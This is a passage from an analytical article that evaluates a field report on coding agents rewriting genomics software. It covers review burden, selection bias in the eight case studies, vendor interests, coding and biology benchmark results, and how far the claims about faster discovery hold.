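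Li and colleagues don't count any savings in review, but they also assume that review won't take longer. An extra hour spent checking an agent's change would halve the saving, and two extra hours would cancel it. Large rewrites can take much longer to review. Danjou, in *I Shipped a Rust Binary. I Can't Write Rust*, says that porting a company's command-line tool took a month of review, and RustQC's checks and corrections took about as long. A typical NumPy change is much smaller, so its review might take only a few minutes longer.

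The number of contributions could matter more. The estimate includes only changes that NumPy's developers accepted, but agents also make it easier for outsiders to send unsolicited changes. If a maintainer spent half an hour on each unsolicited change, 25 a week would use up the 650 hours saved. The people who spend that time reading code may also not be the ones who save time writing it.

Some projects are already setting rules for AI contributions. In July 2026, Biopython's developers discussed a strict policy. One reply in the mailing list thread *Generative AI policy for contributions to Biopython* accepted that copyright and the burden of review were real problems, but argued that a ban would be hard to enforce and would exclude experienced developers who use AI responsibly.

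QIIME 2 is a platform for studying communities of microbes, and other developers can extend it with plugins. Its team worries that people can now generate a whole plugin quickly without fully understanding the code. The team's *Announcing a draft AI policy* sets out draft requirements for plugins distributed with QIIME 2 and only makes recommendations for other plugins, so the strictest rules apply to the code that the team has to support.

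## How far the eight cases generalise

Most of the programs from the eight projects are public and working, so coding agents can do this kind of work, but it is much harder to tell how often they succeed. Li and colleagues collected the accounts after the groups had finished and call the result a "narrow, selected cross-sectional view of current practice". They don't explain how they found the eight groups or how many others they considered.

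People rarely write up failed projects. The field report mentions Feldman's abandoned port of MHCflurry and Ewels's failed rewrites in 2025, but in both cases the same people succeeded later. A group whose agent never produced anything useful would have had little to contribute to the report.

Eight projects would be too few to measure the failure rate even if they were a random sample. If 31% of all such projects failed, the chance of eight successes in a row would still be about 5% (0.69^8).

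The projects also had no comparison group of similar programmers doing the same tasks without an agent, so the accounts can't show how much of each gain came from the agent. For example, an experienced C programmer with a few days to look would probably have found many of the savings in HI.SIM. Ferguson estimates that kuva took "a fraction of the time" a solo developer would have needed, but nobody measured either time.

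This matters less for the largest projects. People had already tried and failed to move MHCflurry off TensorFlow by hand, and Ferguson's group considered a manual rewrite of STAR impractical. When the realistic alternative was no new program, a finished one is good evidence that the agent helped, even without measurements of the time saved.

### The three cases from OpenAI

OpenAI sells Codex, and its staff coordinated the field report and wrote or co-wrote three of the accounts. Those three describe the least human work. Ho gave HI.SIM's agent a single prompt, Bai and Ho mostly told theirs to continue, and Shringarpure describes the hifiasm work as "fairly hands-off" once the evaluation was in place. Most of the other accounts emphasise supervision more. Ferguson's group recommends "partnership over delegation", and the MinosAI group considers expert judgement the most crucial part of its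 project.

The choice of task could explain much of this difference, because HI.SIM and the original bayesm functions gave the agent an existing program to compare against at every step. OpenAI's staff may also be better at prompting their own models, or more inclined to regard the work as autonomous. Readers can't tell from the accounts which of these explanations apply. A laboratory planning a similar project would be safer budgeting for the supervision that Ewels and Ferguson describe.

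The OpenAI accounts are more than advertisements, though. Bai and Ho document four defects in their extensions, with the tests that exposed them, and Shringarpure reports the disappointing result on human reads alongside the better one on simulated reads. Two of the most extensive projects also ran mainly on Anthropic's models. Other contributors also have commercial interests. MinosAI controls access to HelixForge, and Seqera offers one of the assistants used to build RustQC.

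### What outsiders can rerun

Li and colleagues did not reproduce every benchmark, so independent tests would be valuable. The source code is public for every project except HelixForge. The table lists one check an outsider could run for each program.

| Software | Possible check | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| HI.SIM | Compare the old and new versions' output byte for byte | The case study links the code but not the simulated test genomes |
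| cyvcf2 | Build the package and run its tests | None |
| MHCflurry | Compare version 2.2.0 with the last TensorFlow release | The case study doesn't list the 315 test combinations |
| rustar-aligner | Align human reads with it and with STAR 2.7.11b | A human genome index needs a lot of memory |
| RustQC | Run the pipeline with and without it | The original tools are slow on large samples |
| bayesm | Fit the camera data with both versions | The two extensions were still draft pull requests in July 2026 |
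| hifiasm | Assemble the reads from human chromosome 20 with both versions | The case study doesn't link the simulated data |
| svb | Time it against streamvbyte64 | Speed depends heavily on the processor |
| kuva | Draw the test plots | A person has to judge them |
| HelixForge | Request mutations through the website and count them in the output | The code is closed |

An outsider doesn't need the original test data for most of these checks. New data would often be more useful, because the agents may have fitted the programs to the old data. Comparing the two MHCflurry versions on 10,000 randomly chosen combinations would reveal more than repeating the original 315.

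These checks would confirm that the programs work, but they wouldn't measure how well agents write such programs. That would require repeating the development, which would be hard for most of the projects because they involved weeks of human decisions that nobody recorded in full. HI.SIM is the exception because it needed only one prompt. A researcher could give the original code to an agent 20 times and count how often it found a similar saving without changing the output. Running the same experiment with several models would also measure progress between them.

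### Faster software and faster discovery

In OpenAI's announcement, Li and colleagues write that agents improve scientific software and so leave researchers more time for discovery. In the one-sentence summary in OpenAI's news feed, they make the bolder claim that agents are "accelerating software development and discovery in genomics and beyond".

The cases support the claim about software development. Ewels had a beta version of RustQC after a weekend, Ferguson could test an idea for svb in about an hour, and the bayesm port took less than five hours of an engineer's time. The size of the gain is uncertain without a comparison group, but these times are short enough that a substantial gain is likely.

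None of the eight accounts reports a new scientific finding. Bai and Ho used bayesm-rs to repeat a published study of targeted pricing. This repetition tested the software but produced no new finding in economics. Svb's decoding method comes closest, but it is an advance in computing. The claim about discovery therefore rests on the inference that software that is faster or easier to maintain should give researchers more time, and that this time should lead to more discoveries.

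Li and colleagues report that people in seven of the eight projects acted "more as product managers than as traditional software engineers", so some of the time they saved writing code went into checking it. Nobody recorded whether they spent more time on research.

Faster computing may not speed up a discovery much either. Suppose a study of one RNA sample takes a year, from the laboratory work to the published paper. Cutting quality control from 15 hours and 34 minutes to 15 minutes would shorten the study by about 0.2%. With 50 samples processed one after another, the saving would be 32 days, but a laboratory that needed results quickly would normally process them in parallel.

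Faster software is more likely to lead to discoveries when it makes a new kind of study practical. If MHCflurry's slowest training step really takes an hour instead of a week, its developers could try hundreds of designs in a month instead of four. One of them might predict vaccine targets better, which laboratory experiments could test. HelixForge could similarly help someone build a better variant caller. Either result would be much stronger evidence that faster software helps discovery than a speed benchmark is.

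AI research offers some evidence that the whole chain can work. METR, which evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's progress with access to internal data. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, although it had no controlled experiment.

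This result may not carry over to genomics. An experiment in AI research is a program, so better code and more computing power can produce a result directly, but a biologist may still have to wait for cells to grow or patients to respond.

AI can also make discoveries without speeding up research software. In October 2026, OpenAI published new mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, and a computer can check a formal one, but testing a new claim about a disease usually requires new data.

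### Rewrites outside the field report

Other groups have done similar work, which makes it unlikely that the eight projects succeeded by luck. Li and colleagues point to three groups with larger programmes of agent-assisted development:

- Fulcrum Genomics, a software company, wrote fgumi, a set of tools for *unique molecular identifiers*. These are short tags that a laboratory attaches to each DNA molecule before copying it, so that software can later recognise the copies.
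- Johan Henriksson's group rewrote established programs in Rust, including Prokka, which marks the genes in a bacterial genome, and Circos, which draws circular plots of genomes.
- Kuan-lin Huang's laboratory wrote fastVEP, a Rust version of the Variant Effect Predictor, which works out what a genetic variant does to nearby genes.

Along with edgePython, rammap and hickit_rs, these projects show that agents can help many different people translate genomics software. They can't be used to estimate the failure rate, because developers usually publish a rewrite only after finishing it. Henriksson is unusually open in reporting three failed attempts to translate BLAST.

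The projects are also less independent than one might expect from the number of groups. Li and colleagues thank Henriksson, as well as Nils Homer and Tim Fennell of Fulcrum, for discussions. Rob Patro, who made two of the other Rust ports, is a co-author of the field report and leads the rustar-aligner project.

Most of these projects share the features that helped the eight groups: an older program already existed, its source code was available, and the developers knew what its output should look like. Ewels had never written Rust, but he had built the first version of the pipeline that RustQC serves. Someone who knew neither the language nor the science would have had trouble recognising when a difference the agent called "acceptable" was a mistake.

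### Genomics and other fields

Seven of the eight cases come from the life sciences, and genomics suits coding agents in some ways. Its programs mostly read and write standard file formats, and much of their output is letters, positions and counts, which can be checked for an exact match. Developers can also test many of the programs on a small sample. For example, an agent can align 10,000 yeast reads, study the differences and try again many times in a day.

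A climate model would be harder to check because weather is *chaotic*: tiny differences grow until they affect the whole result. The same thing happens if you repeatedly replace a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*). A small error roughly doubles at each step on average, so a rounding difference in the sixteenth decimal place can change the entire answer after about 53 steps.

A translated climate model that adds numbers in a different order would therefore eventually produce different weather, even if every formula was correct. Its developers could compare short runs, before the differences grow, or averages over many long runs. But several of bayesm's faulty samplers passed a comparison of averages. Long runs can also take weeks on a supercomputer, which is too long for an agent to repeat the comparison after every small change.

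Physics also provides checks that genomics lacks. In a simulation of planets orbiting a star, the total energy should stay constant, so a steady rise would reveal a mistake even without an older program to compare against. Some equations also have exact solutions for simple cases, such as a single planet on an elliptical orbit, and a program's output can be checked against them. Agents might do well on physics software that has such tests and much worse on software that doesn't. The eight cases include no physics, climate or astronomy projects, so they don't show which kind of software is more common.

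### Benchmarks that count failures

A benchmark gives every model the same tasks and records which ones each model fails, which a collection of case studies can't do. DeepSWE, which Li and colleagues cite, is a programming benchmark. According to *DeepSWE Measuring frontier coding agents*, its developers wrote the tasks from scratch so that no model could have seen the solutions during training. The tasks cover 91 code repositories and five programming languages. Handwritten tests check what the finished software does rather than how the agent wrote it.

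The hifiasm and cyvcf2 projects used GPT-5.5, while Ferguson's group used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 for rustar-aligner, svb and kuva. On one version of the leaderboard, GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks and Sonnet 4.6 solved 32%, each plus or minus four percentage points. Some of the frustrations in Ferguson's account may therefore reflect a weaker model. It is also misleading to compare the amount of supervision across projects as if they had all used the same agent.

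*DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (theanonymousone, 2026), a repost of a later table, gives scores for 113 tasks as of 20 June 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 70% at an average cost of $21.63 per task, and GPT-5.5 solved 67% at $7.23. The difference in scores is within the margin of error, but Claude Fable 5 cost about three times as much per task.

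None of the eight accounts lists what the agents cost to run. Heavy users can spend much more than these benchmark prices. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) puts the median use of agents at OpenAI in October at $2,400 per researcher per day at list prices, or $52,800 over a month with 22 working days. A geneticist working on one package would probably use a small fraction of that, but the field report gives no basis for an estimate.

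FrontierSWE tests larger projects, and by July agents had completed none of its five from-scratch tasks. This is compatible with rustar-aligner, which is also a large program written from scratch, because the benchmark agents worked alone. Ferguson's agent could read and run STAR, and people supervised it for weeks.

The benchmark changed in September 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 tasks, each with a limit of 20 hours. One task, similar to what Ferguson's group did with STAR, is to rewrite git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, in the language Zig. Other tasks cover scientific computing and AI research, such as training a weather-forecasting model and decoding speech from recordings of brain activity.

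Each model attempts every task five times and gets a score from 0 to 100%. Repeated attempts show how much an agent's work varies, whereas each case study describes a single project. But version 2 has different tasks and gives partial credit, so an average score alone can't show whether agents can now complete the five older tasks.

### Writing software and analysing data

DeepSWE and much of FrontierSWE test whether an agent can build software. Discoveries also require interpreting data. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests this with 129 problems in computational biology. Each gives the agent a messy dataset, a short description of the experiment and a quantity to estimate. The agent has to decide which data to trust and which method to use.

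OpenAI simulated all the datasets, so it knows the right answers. It adjusted the problems so that reasonable methods lead to accepted answers and plausible mistakes don't. Outside experts reviewed 82 of the problems, and reviewers estimated that a typical problem would take a human expert 20 to 40 hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7% of the problems in June 2026, or 31.5% in its more expensive Pro mode. That was a large advance on GPT-5, which scored below 5% when OpenAI began building the original, easier GeneBench. But the agent isn't much use alone, even at a few dollars per problem, because a laboratory that gave it ten such analyses would get about seven wrong answers and need an expert to identify them.

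GPT-5.6 Sol solved nearly six times as many problems as GPT-5.2, which implies that GPT-5.2 solved about 5%. But GPT-5.2 translated most of bayesm with little guidance, so translating a statistics package and using one well are evidently different skills, at least for that model. This is another reason to treat the claims about discovery and software separately.

One reviewer, Lex Flagel of the genomics company Gencove, thought most of the agents failed on faults in the data, such as samples with swapped ancestry labels, and said they "aren't cautious enough about data issues". Similarly, the agents in the eight projects were too ready to accept small differences from the original programs.

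The benchmark has weaknesses too. OpenAI built it and used its own models to make the problems harder, which it suspected might disadvantage those models. Simulated data can also leave out faults nobody thought to simulate. OpenAI expected that models might solve nearly all the problems by the end of 2026 if progress continued at the same pace, so the June scores are a poor guide to what later models can do.

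### Longer tasks without help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) also examines how the company's own staff use agents. An AI classifier judged whether past tasks had succeeded and how long they would have taken a person. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

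A follow-up in November estimated how often agents succeeded without any human intervention:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Such a change could have a large effect on the success rate, because success varied widely between kinds of work. EconoTimes reports that from August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

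If those two kinds of work were the only ones and monitoring made up 20% of the tasks, the overall success rate would be 36%. If monitoring's share rose to 60%, the rate would rise to 57% even if the agents had not improved. OpenAI's September data show a notable increase in monitoring work between January and August, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the doubling this explains.

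The 25% figure is probably the more relevant one for projects such as HI.SIM and hifiasm, because code that runs finished models also has to be fast and correct. The figure doesn't support the claim, made in the summary of Udinmwen's TechRadar article (2026), that agents failed at the other 75%. Some of those tasks may have succeeded after a person stepped in, which is how most of the eight projects worked.

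### Which limits newer models have moved

The models in the case studies were already behind the best ones by late 2026. Agents have improved most clearly in how much work they can do without help, even if a change in tasks accounts for part of OpenAI's figures. A newer agent would probably need fewer reminders to continue when porting bayesm, and fewer course corrections during a large rewrite.

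There is less evidence that newer agents can work without people checking what they do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested six models on real tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmarks.

Hong's tasks come from one organisation and may have little in common with scientific programming. Even so, the result makes it risky to assume that a newer model can replace the external tests the eight groups used.

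The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI researchers interviewed in November also criticised the agents' research judgement, and said that people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said Codex had helped to produce key insights about training for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If that continues, agents may begin to help decide what to try, a decision people made in nearly all of the eight projects.

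These studies leave other limits untested, including whether a newer model can spot overlapping labels in a plot or would notice that a sampler needs simulation-based calibration. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from tests of public models, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. For scientific software, researchers could extend a blind test of kuva's plots to the original faulty versions of bayesm's samplers and HelixForge's strand audit, and count how many faults newer agents find.
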